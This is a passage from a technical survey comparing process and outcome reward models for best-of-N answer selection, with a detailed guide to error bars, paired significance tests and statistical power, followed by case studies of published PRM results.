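A PRM's best-of-N score depends on the rule for aggregating step scores as well as on the model, which further complicates the comparison. Zhang and colleagues used the product of step scores throughout their main tables, but found that PRMs trained on rollouts selected clearly better with the last step's score. A rollout label estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so the last estimate already covers the whole solution. For PRMs trained on human or language-model labels, the product and the minimum worked better.

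The importance of the Qwen team's objection depends on what the user needs. Best-of-N accuracy is the right measure for someone who needs only the final number, since a lucky solution is then as good as a sound one, but not for someone who needs a proof or a decision they can defend. In Zhao and colleagues' rule-based tasks, an average of 40.2% of correct decisions came with incomplete grounds, such as rejecting a claim for a missed deadline while overlooking a valid waiver. They also plotted the share of selected responses with complete grounds against N. At N = 16, selection by the full-response ORM raised that share from 51.0% to 59.5%, and a reward model trained on completeness labels raised it to 60.7%. The completeness-trained model also had slightly higher answer accuracy than the ORM, 82.5% against 82.0%.

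## How to tell a selection gain from chance

Zhao and colleagues' completeness-trained reward model beat their full-response ORM by half a point. A lead like that could disappear if the experiment were repeated with different benchmark questions, different candidates from the generator, or a new training run for the reward model. Each of these adds noise, and an error bar can account for one but not the others.

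### Three sources of noise

A benchmark of 500 maths problems is a sample from all the similar problems that somebody could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds on this idea, and much of the current advice on error bars for language-model tests goes back to that paper. If the aim is to measure a skill, the error bar has to allow for a different draw of questions. (If only those 500 problems matter, it doesn't.)

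Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from questions and the noise from sampled answers with the law of total variance. Let $A(x,\epsilon)$ be 1 if the selected candidate for question $x$ is correct and 0 if not, where $\epsilon$ stands for the luck of the draw of candidates. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb E_\epsilon[A]\big]+\mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

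The first term on the right is question noise, which arises because the selector's chance of success differs from one question to the next. The second is candidate noise, the random variation that remains when the question is fixed. Dividing their sum by the number of questions gives the variance of the benchmark average.

Rerunning selection on the same questions measures only the second term. A selector that always succeeds on 70% of questions and always fails on the rest scores exactly 70% on every rerun, so an error bar based on reruns has zero width. But a new set of 500 questions would typically move the result by about two percentage points, since $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/500}=0.020$.

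A standard error calculated across questions covers the noise from both the choice of questions and the draw of candidates, even when each question gets only one set of candidates. The generator draws separately for each question, so luck in the draws already adds to the spread between questions. The standard error doesn't cover training noise, because one reward model scores every question and a lucky training run can raise the results on many of them together.

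| Source of the error bar | Questions | Candidates | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns with new candidates, same questions and reward model | No | Yes | No |
| Spread across questions, one draw each | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spread across questions, each averaged over many draws | Yes | What averaging leaves | No |
| Retrained reward models, same questions and candidates | No | No | Yes |

### Paired tests

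Two selectors normally choose from the same candidates for the same questions, so the natural comparison goes question by question. Let $d_i$ be the new selector's result on question $i$ minus the old selector's. It is 1 if only the new one is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 if they agree. The steps are:

1. Average the $d_i$ over all $n$ questions to get the gain $\bar d$.
2. Calculate the paired standard error:

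$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

3. Divide the gain by the standard error to get $z$. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur 5% of the time if the selectors were equally good.
4. Report the 95% interval, $\bar d\pm1.96\,\text{SE}$.

Here are two invented comparisons on 500 questions. In both, the new selector gains three points.

| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 |
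|---|---|---|
| Only the new selector is right | 30 | 60 |
| Only the old selector is right | 15 | 45 |
| Gain (points) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard error (points) | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 95% interval (points) | 0.4 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| z | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The first gain is probably real, but the second could easily be luck. The selectors disagree on 45 questions in the first comparison and 105 in the second, and more disagreements leave more room for chance to change the total. A reader can't tell which case applies from two published accuracies, say 70% and 73%. Treating them as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 2.9 points and a z of only 1.05, so even the first gain would look like chance. Papers that compare selectors should therefore report the number of questions won and lost.

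*McNemar's test* works from those two counts. It drops the questions on which the selectors agree and asks whether the rest look like fair coin flips. With $W$ wins and $L$ losses, the exact version calculates how often $W+L$ flips would give a split at least that uneven. For larger counts there is an approximation, which without a small-sample correction is

$$z=\frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}}$$

This gives $15/\sqrt{45}=2.2$ and $15/\sqrt{105}=1.5$, matching the table. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free Python library for these tests, uses the exact version below 25 disagreements and a chi-squared version with a continuity correction above that. The correction subtracts 1 from the gap between wins and losses. The corrected p-values for the two comparisons are 0.04 and 0.17.

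The exact version of the test matters when there are few disagreements. With eight wins and two losses, the approximate formula gives $z=1.9$, just short of the usual 5% significance threshold. The exact probability that ten fair coin flips split at least that unevenly is 11%.

The *paired bootstrap* reaches the same place by simulation:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
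2. Keep both selectors' results for each drawn question together, and recalculate the gain.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the recalculated gains as the interval.

Wang shows that the paired standard error, the bootstrap and the sign test (the coin-flip argument behind McNemar's test) give nearly the same answer for a simple difference in accuracy. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the quantity is complicated. Headroom recovered is a complicated quantity because both gains in the ratio depend on which questions are in the test. A bootstrap can recalculate the whole ratio for each resample.

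The bootstrap should resample questions and keep each question's candidates fixed. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ordinary bootstrap fails for a top-scored candidate, because the original winner appears in at least 63% of resamples and wins each of them. The paper reports standard errors for accuracies averaged over problems and repeated runs.

If the accuracies come from the exact pool estimator, each question's result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The standard error and the bootstrap work on fractions without any change, but McNemar's test needs each result to be either right or wrong.

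### How many questions it takes

A test can also miss a real gain. Its *power* is the chance that it detects a gain of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, Miller's sample-size formula comes down to

$$n=\frac{7.85\times\operatorname{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true gain and $\operatorname{Var}(d)$ is the variance of the question-level differences. With right-or-wrong results, that variance is the share of questions on which the selectors disagree, minus $\delta^2$.

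If the selectors disagree on 9% of questions, as in the first comparison, detecting a true three-point gain takes about 780 questions. If they disagree on 21%, it takes about 1,820. With only 500 questions, the power is about 61% and 31%, respectively. Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. With 21% disagreement and 500 questions, an observed gain must be at least four points to be significant, so the test always overestimates a true three-point gain when it detects one.

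On most tests, someone comparing two similar models can expect a disagreement rate of about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of either model. Wang measured paired noise on more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that $\operatorname{Var}(d)$ is usually close to this value. Suppose two similar models both solve a given question with probability $u$. They disagree on it with probability $2u(1-u)$. If $u$ varies across questions according to a Beta$(p,1-p)$ distribution, which is concentrated near 0 and 1 and fits the measured data well, the average of $2u(1-u)$ is exactly $p(1-p)$. At 70% accuracy, the expected disagreement rate is 21%, as in the second comparison.

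Two reward models that choose from the same candidates should disagree less often than this. Wang's models answer independently, but the selectors' results depend on the same sample, and they will often pick the same candidate. So $p(1-p)$ is a cautious estimate for planning a comparison of selectors, and a pilot run on a few hundred questions would give a better one.

Small tests can reliably detect only large gains. AIME, an American school maths contest that researchers often use as a benchmark, has 30 questions a year across two papers. With one selection per question, the smallest result that passes the exact test is six wins and no losses, a gain of 20 points. Five wins and no losses would happen by chance 6% of the time. Under Miller's illustrative variances, the smallest gain of one language model over another that 30 questions can detect with 80% power is about 34 points with one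 answer per question and 19 points with ten. Sampling more answers would never bring it below 17 points.

Hard questions don't make up for a small sample. A single success on a famous open problem is convincing because nobody could have guessed the solution. But Wang argues that once several systems succeed on some of the questions, the usual statistical standard applies, because successes and failures vary by chance as on any other test.

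Averaging over more draws helps more on larger tests. Wang found that sampling noise is usually larger than question noise in paired comparisons, and that averaging removes it. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from sampling was typically more than twice the standard error from questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models was 11 points with an unpaired test, 8 with a paired test, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

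The balance between question noise and sampling noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, question noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and sampling noise was larger at 0.8, with about the same total. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this can turn sampling noise into question noise, which averaging over repeated samples does not remove. A lower temperature would also hurt best-of-N by making the candidates more alike.

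With enough draws, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. A test can detect that a selector with a 61% chance of being right on every question is better than one with a 60% chance, but we still have to judge whether one percentage point justifies running a second model.

### Related questions and repeated comparisons

The standard error above assumes that questions are independent, but often they aren't. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests include the same problem in several languages. A selector that does well on one question in such a group will probably do well on the others, so a thousand of these questions carry less information than a thousand independent ones.

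The remedy is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them. For groups $c$,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Deviations in the same direction within a group add up in the clustered standard error. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in different languages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

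Repeated runs on the same questions also form groups, so four runs on 500 questions do not give 2,000 independent results. If the selector got the same result on each question in all four runs, pooling them would make the standard error half its proper size. Averaging the runs for each question first, then computing the standard error from the spread of the 500 averages, avoids this.

Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests 20 useless selectors, each independently with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. Studies of selection can involve many comparisons because each reward model can be tested with different aggregation rules, values of N and sets of benchmarks.

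*Holm's correction* keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The three-point gain in the first comparison, at $p=0.04$, passes as a single test but would fail as the smallest of three p-values, where the threshold is 0.017. The more lenient *Benjamini-Hochberg* correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, which suits an early search through many reward models.

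A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant; they were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. The analysis was unpaired because only overall scores were available, and a paired test might have found some of these gaps significant.

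The accuracies along one best-of-N curve come from the same questions and mostly the same candidates, so a selector's lead at N = 4, 8, 12 and 16 is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

### The training run

Zhao and colleagues handle related questions with a jackknife, which works by leaving things out. Many of their questions share a source document, so they remove one group of linked sources at a time, from both selectors, and recalculate the gain. If there are $G$ groups, and $\hat\theta_{-g}$ is the gain without group $g$, the basic formula is

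$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\hat\theta_{-g}-\bar\theta\big)^2$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the $\hat\theta_{-g}$. A gain that depends on a few documents will change a lot when those documents go, and the standard error will be large. Their version keeps the task types separate. They use the exact pool estimator, so no extra noise comes from sampling subsets.

The reported intervals are conditional on the collected responses and the fitted models, so they leave out variation between training runs. Each reward model was therefore trained three times, with the spread reported separately. On questions with both right and wrong candidates, the model trained on completeness labels averaged 79.2% accuracy at N = 16, against 77.6% for the full-response ORM. The standard deviation over its three training runs was 2.9 points, so its average has a standard error of about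 1.7 points. That is about as large as the 1.6-point gain, even before counting any variation in the ORM.

In another check, changing how much each training example counted lowered the completeness-trained model's accuracy to 77.1%, slightly below the ORM's. The evidence that completeness labels improve accuracy is therefore weak, including the half-point lead on the full set of questions. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the gain in complete reasoning, which the labels directly target. That gain was 2.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3 over training runs, but it shrank to 0.8 under the other weighting.

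Random variation in training can produce a statistically significant difference between models. Wang compared pairs of language models that differed only in their random training seed. More pairs differed significantly on one question-answering test than chance would predict, though fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A significant paired test between two reward models is therefore evidence that one *fitted model* selects better than the other, but showing that its training method is better requires training each model several times.

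### A case: synthetic errors in logic problems

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, propose a way to produce step labels with few resources and test it with best-of-8. The paper is a good example because it reports no intervals, significance tests, repeated training runs or test-set sizes for the selection results, but its tables allow several checks.

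The training data start from logic puzzles that a program can verify. The program builds a chain of steps, each of which applies a rule to known facts, and a symbolic prover confirms that every step follows. The program then corrupts one step. For example, if the rule is that exactly one of two statements is true, and the first is true, the second must be false, but a corrupted step concludes that both are true. The prover recalculates the later steps as if the false conclusion were correct, so the rest of the chain stays coherent.

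For errors of this kind, the prover also checks whether the corrupted conclusion can be derived from the earlier steps, and discards the example if it can. Other errors are in the structure of the argument. A step might use a fact that no earlier step has established, rely on circular reasoning, or repeat something already proved. A language model then turns the correct and corrupted chains into everyday stories with the same characters and facts, so that the wording reveals as little as possible about which chain is corrupted.

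This produces a pair of solutions in which the first error is known without human annotation. The full training set has 20,000 examples and eleven error types. Three confusions about "and", "or" and "exactly one" make up 54% of the set, so it covers a narrow range of the mistakes that language models make. The PRM learns to rate the corrupted step and every step after it as false.

Chi and Wang trained one PRM from Llama-3.1-8B and another from Qwen-2.5-7B. Each PRM chose among eight candidates from its own base model, ranking them by their lowest step score. The table compares the PRMs with majority voting and with the same base models used as scorers without this training. The averages are those printed in the paper.

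| Accuracy (%) | Llama, untrained scorer | Llama PRM | Llama, voting | Qwen, untrained scorer | Qwen PRM | Qwen, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 57.5 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 54.3 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| LogicNLI | 47.2 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 52.7 | 39.2 |
| MMLU-Pro without maths | 49.8 | 58.4 | 47.0 | 40.9 | 45.8 | 40.4 |
| ANLI | 72.9 | 77.2 | 79.0 | 65.5 | 69.1 | 80.2 |
| Temporal reasoning | 41.2 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
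| Object tracking | 39.1 | 39.6 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 56.2 | 31.3 |
| HANS | 62.0 | 72.1 | 81.1 | 71.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |
| Average | 52.8 | 59.1 | 57.4 | 56.7 | 61.5 | 54.0 |

The gain over the untrained scorers is fairly convincing. Both PRMs improve on all seven datasets, although two of the Llama gains are half a point or less. If we apply the coin-flip argument to datasets instead of questions, all seven would favor the same scorer by chance 1.6% of the time. The case is stronger because the pattern holds for two base models. The gain is harder to interpret, however, because the tables omit single-sample accuracy. Without it, we can't rule out that the untrained scorers choose no better than at random, or even worse.

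The evidence that the new PRMs beat other trained PRMs is much weaker. The best alternative averaged 57.5% for Llama and 61.0% for Qwen, which is 1.6 and 0.5 points behind. The new PRMs score higher on four of seven datasets for Llama and five of seven for Qwen, but chance alone would often produce results as good. If each dataset had 500 questions, Wang's rule would put the standard error of the average difference near 0.8 points, so the Qwen lead would be well within noise and the Llama lead would be borderline.

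Voting is the more important baseline because it needs no reward model. The Qwen PRM beats voting on six of seven datasets (p = 0.125), but nearly half of its average lead comes from object tracking alone. The Llama PRM beats voting on only three of the seven.

The Llama voting figures also contain a mistake. As of June 2026, the paper gave voting an average of 57.4%, below the PRM's 59.1%, but the seven scores in the column average 60.9%, which would put voting ahead. The oracle's printed average of 86.0% doesn't match its seven scores either, which average 80.8%. On temporal reasoning, the oracle has 60.4% and voting has 72.0%, which is impossible if both select from the same pool of candidates, because the oracle gets the highest possible score on that pool.

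At least one temporal score must be wrong, and errors in both would explain all the discrepancies. If the printed averages and the scores on the other six datasets are correct, the temporal scores should be about 47.5% for voting and 96.9% for the oracle. Both values are possible. The PRM would then beat voting on four of seven datasets and on average. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, and the averages could be wrong instead. Until corrected figures or question-level results are available, the claim that the Llama PRM beats voting has no reliable support.

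Chi and Wang also tested whether training on logic helps a model find mistakes in maths. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's average F1 rose from 4.1% without the new data to 10.0% with 5,000 examples and 19.2% with 20,000. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, so a 15-point rise is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The smaller training set did not help on every type of problem. The score on olympiad problems fell from 5.3% to 4.1% with 5,000 examples, then rose to 18.6% with the full set. Chi and Wang did only one training run at each size, so we can't tell how much of that drop and recovery is due to chance. The final average of 19.2% is also low compared with the 28.9% reached by the weakest of the four PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained to compare label sources.

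## The case for scoring each reasoning step

Chi and Wang generated step labels from logic puzzles because human labels are expensive, and other groups have tried many ways to cut that cost. The effort is worthwhile only if a reward model can learn something from step labels that it can't learn from final answers. Supporters of PRMs give two main reasons to think it can.

First, step labels show where a solution goes wrong. If a ten-step solution reaches a wrong answer, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while step labels show which step contains it. The two kinds of label carry the same information about a fully correct solution, as Lightman and colleagues point out, so the extra information comes only from incorrect ones. A PRM should therefore learn more from each wrong solution than an outcome reward model would, especially when the solution is long. Zheng,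 Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that judging only the outcome works less well as reasoning tasks get longer.

The second reason to score each step is that outcome labels also reward solutions that reach the right answer by luck, so an ORM learns to accept some bad reasoning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theory paper, describes step-level feedback as a way to correct such cases. In the ProcessBench labels, these solutions were rare in grade-school maths but common on the hardest problems.

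### From a near tie to a clear lead

The first large comparison found almost no difference between the two kinds of reward model. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter generator on GSM8K's worked solutions. It produced 96 candidates per problem, and each reward model selected among them by weighted voting.

| Selector | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
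|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The PRM's lead of 0.7 points in final answers amounts to about nine of the 1,319 test problems, which is less than one standard error by Wang's $p(1-p)$ rule. The last column comes from human checks of 200 solutions per selector, so the gap there is about two solutions. The raters disagreed on more solutions than that, as the ORM's rate is 0.6% if both raters have to see an error and 8.3% if one is enough.

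The PRM also started from the trained ORM's parameters because 1,560 labelled solutions were too few to train it from scratch. The experiment therefore measures what a small set of step labels adds to an ORM, and on these problems they added very little.

One result helps explain why. The ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it. Perhaps the easiest way to predict a wrong answer is to look for bad steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to GSM8K. If it holds more widely, an ORM already does much of what a PRM is trained to do.

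In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4, before any reinforcement learning), far more human feedback and the harder MATH data set. Their own data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as valid but unhelpful ones. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current best PRM, which must have misjudged at least one step. They added 4,500 of MATH's test problems to the training set and kept the other 500, now the MATH500 benchmark, for testing.

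On those 500 problems, the ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM, which reached the 78.2% mentioned earlier, beat both at every N, and its margin grew with N. Combining the PRM with voting did not noticeably improve the results.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM had 100 random samples per problem, about ten times as much data as the PRM, but none of the hand-picked wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They took base models pretrained with about 200 times less compute, sampled up to 200 solutions per problem, and used the large PRM in place of human annotators. Each set of solutions got three kinds of label:

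- the large PRM's verdict on each step;
- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution;
- a check of the final answer.

Averaged over three training runs, step verdicts gave the best selection among 500 candidates at every training-set size. Whole-solution verdicts came next, clearly ahead of final-answer checks, because the large PRM can often catch solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step verdicts did better still because they also show where the mistake is. The results therefore support both reasons for using step labels, although the labels came from another PRM, which a smaller PRM may be able to imitate more easily than an ORM can.

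Lightman and colleagues also tested the two large reward models on exams published after the base model's training data had been collected. These included AP exams, which are American school exams at university entry level, and the AMC, a school maths competition. Each selector chose from 100 candidates per problem.

| Exam | Problems | ORM | Majority voting | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
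| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 71.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 61.3% | 72.9% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224 problems.) The PRM's 9.1-point lead over the ORM is about three standard errors by Wang's rule, so it is unlikely to be luck. The PRM solved about 27 more problems than voting did, but 17 of those were on the AMC. The ORM scored below voting on all three AP exams. These are the same two reward models, whose training data differed, so the result is good evidence for this PRM and weaker evidence for step labels in general.

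### Labels from rollouts

Few groups can afford to pay people to check 75,000 solutions. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced rollout labels, which need only problems with known answers. A language model, called the completer, finishes a solution $K$ times from step $t$, and the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. Some later methods use the share of correct completions as a "soft" label.

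These labels measure whether the completer can still reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is right. If a single completion succeeds with probability $q$, the step gets a "correct" label with probability

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, at least one of eight completions will succeed 57% of the time, and the step will be labeled correct. A sound step in a problem so hard that the completer finishes it correctly only one time in ten will be labeled correct just as often, and wrong the other 43% of the time. Extra completions don't help distinguish the two steps, because both have the same $q$. A different completer would give different labels for the same solution.

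A failed completion is weak evidence against a step if the completer usually fails on that problem. A method called SCAN tries to correct for this by first measuring how often the completer solves each problem.

PRMs trained on noisy rollout labels can still select well. When Math-Shepherd's PRM selected among answers from a Mistral-7B model already trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 33.0% to 43.5% on MATH. These gains are over a single answer, so they don't show how much the step labels contributed. Label noise seems to matter less for selecting answers than for finding errors, which fits Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources.

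### Step scores without step labels

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* separates the type of reward model from the type of label used to train it. A model can score every step even if it was trained only on labels for whether each final answer was right. The difficulty is *credit assignment*, or working out which steps deserve credit or blame for the result. Three methods from 2026 approach this problem differently.

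*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* treats a solution as being in one of two states, valid or broken. For each step, the reward model predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes broken reasoning. The probability $p_t$ that the solution is valid after step $t$ is then

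$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

starting from $p_0=1$. In one of the paper's examples, a solution is going well ($p_2=0.992$) until step 3 mishandles a periodic function. The model gives that step a break probability of 0.895 and a repair probability of 0.011, and $p_3$ falls to 0.104. The final value is the candidate's score. An outcome label trains this final value, and since it depends on every earlier break and repair probability, the training signal reaches all the steps. The method also uses some human labels, from a random 20% of PRM800K, so it reduces the need for step labels without removing it.

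Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use no step labels. They assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. Their model gives an error probability $p_t$ to the solution up to each step and combines these into one prediction for the whole:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training then compares $\hat p$ with the outcome label. Steps with higher estimated error probabilities get more weight in $\hat p$, so training attributes more of a wrong answer to them. The constant $\alpha$ (a temperature, unrelated to the break probability above) controls this effect, and a smaller value strengthens it. With error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, $\hat p$ is 0.87 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.52 at $\alpha=1$, while a plain average gives 0.37.

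Taking the maximum would match the assumption exactly, but it failed when Jia and colleagues tried it. The model learned to assign nearly zero error probability to every step except the last, which made it an ORM. Their weighting prevents this by giving every step some of the training signal.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents a generative method called TIPS. The reward model writes out its reasoning about a candidate, then a verdict on each step, then a verdict on the final answer. It earns a reward of 1 if the last verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For each candidate, training samples a group of these checks and strengthens or weakens each one according to its reward minus the group's average. If six of eight checks reach the right verdict, every token in those six gets +0.25 and every token in the other two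 gets −0.75. The step verdicts get no reward of their own, so they improve only if careful step checking leads to better final verdicts.

Fan and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

$Z$ is the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $R$ the model's internal representation before it writes anything, and $P_e$ the model's error rate on the outcome. $I$ measures shared information, $H$ measures uncertainty, and $H_b$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event. The bound is high when the outcome is hard to predict before the model writes anything, the final verdicts are accurate, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. If a model can reach the verdict by a shortcut, the bound gives no guarantee. Something like this happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,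 which kept getting better at judging outcomes during training while its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined.

The best-of-N results of the three methods come from different generators and tests, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Test | Majority voting | Strong trained baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning State Propagation | MATH500, six generators, N = 8 to 128 | Not reported | 74.1% (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 74.4% |
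| Weakest-link weighting | MATH500, three generators, N = 8 to 64 | 50.2% | 54.2% (SCAN) | 55.2% |
| TIPS | Five maths benchmarks, one generator, N = 8 | 67.8% | 69.2% (SCAN) | 73.3% |

Reasoning State Propagation roughly matches a PRM that had far more step-level supervision. An ordinary PRM trained on the same 20% of PRM800K reached only 69.1%, but the scoring rule may have lowered that result. The experiment used each PRM's last step score, and a PRM trained only up to the first mistake is better suited to using the product of all step scores.

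The selection test did not compare the weakest-link method with PRMs trained on human labels, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method still trails such PRMs. Its lead over voting depends heavily on the generator. Averaged over N, the lead was 9.9 points with the weak Mistral-7B, 3.7 with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.1 with Qwen2.5-7B.

How a method assigns credit matters. In the same test, an older outcome-trained method called ImplicitPRM averaged 49.6%, slightly below voting. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that ImplicitPRM's training constrains only the sum of the scores within a solution, and the same sum can be divided among the steps in many ways. Their alternative trains the score at every point in the solution to predict the final outcome. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this raised best-of-N accuracy from 26.3% to 28.1%.

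TIPS has the largest lead over its trained baseline, but most of it comes from the underlying model. Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached 72.8% when simply prompted to check the solution, and reward-model training added only half a point. The same training raised the model's ProcessBench score from 60.3% to 85.2%, so a large improvement in finding errors made almost no difference to selection. The selection rule may be part of the reason. TIPS compares step verdicts only among candidates whose final answer it judges correct, so selection depends mostly on its judgement of the whole solution.

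### How much of the advantage remains

In each comparison below, the two reward models share a base model and choose from the same candidates. The comparisons differ in whether the two models were also trained on the same solutions.

| Comparison | Same training solutions? | Gain from step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, PRM against ORM | No, the PRM had 1,560 extra | 0.7 points |
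| Lightman and colleagues, large models | No | 9.1 points on the exams |
| Lightman and colleagues, small models | Yes | Clear at every training-set size |
| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, both kinds of label against outcome labels alone | No, the step-labelled solutions were extra | 0.2 points |
| Jia and colleagues, rollout labels against outcome labels alone | Yes | −1.4 points |

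The small-model experiment by Lightman and colleagues is the best evidence for step labels. The test by Jia and colleagues is equally well matched, since both of its models use 445,000 solutions from Math-Shepherd's data set, but its step labels are automatic and noisy. The 1.4-point difference is only about one standard error, so the safest reading is that rollout labels brought no benefit over a good use of final answers. Neither model is an ordinary ORM, so the test doesn't show whether scoring steps is better than scoring whole solutions.

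The 0.2-point gain in the fourth row is harder to reconcile with the 2023 results. Outcome labels alone gave 74.2%, and adding tens of thousands of human step labels raised this to 74.4%, a difference of one problem in 500. Several differences between the experiments could explain the change. The outcome labels came from AceMath's training data, which Liu and colleagues had filtered with another reward model, removing some of the lucky answers that hurt ORMs. Lightman and colleagues saw a similar benefit from cleaner outcome labels. Their 2023 test also selected from 500 candidates, and the advantage of their large PRM grew with N, whereas the newer test stops at 128. Newer base models such as Qwen3-4B have also had much more training in mathematical reasoning and may already be able to check a step, as the untrained judge's 72.8% in the TIPS experiment suggests.

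Step labels remain useful for finding mistakes. Removing them from Reasoning State Propagation lowered its ProcessBench score from 65.8% to 56.2%. They also help with beam search, where a reward model ranks unfinished solutions and the generator continues only the best ones. Without step labels, beam search accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.5%. For choosing among finished solutions, though, step labels now have only a very small advantage over well-prepared outcome labels.

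Almost all this evidence comes from school and competition maths, where answers are easy to check and one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. The main exceptions among the selection tests are the 105 physics and chemistry questions in the AP exams. Jia and colleagues tried their method on solutions from 14 subjects, using data made for a reward model called VersaPRM, but measured only how well it found the first error. Lee and colleagues compared reward models for selection across that many subjects, and the most robust was one that judges the whole solution. The link between steps and outcomes is also weaker in tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as searching the web or using software tools. Fan and colleagues found smaller gains in locating errors in these tasks, and point out that an agent can fail by leaving out a necessary action even if every step it took was reasonable.

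## The case for judging the whole solution

Supporters of whole-solution judging argue that every extra step scored is another opportunity for the reward model to make an error. They add that reliable step labels are hard to get in subjects such as law and medicine, where checking a line of reasoning takes an expert. A verdict on the whole solution needs only one label, which the answer key provides for exam questions. Ideally, the reward model examines the steps and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it can disregard a mistake that the solution later corrects.

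Most of the evidence comes from a study that Lee and colleagues released in October 2025 and have since revised. They trained discriminative and generative versions of both the ORM and the PRM from the same base models, then used all four to select from the same candidates.

### Four reward models, fourteen subjects

For maths, they trained on PRM800K, the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. The ORMs learned from the same labels, with a solution counted as correct only if the annotators had passed every step. As in earlier work, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and the generative models beat the discriminative ones.

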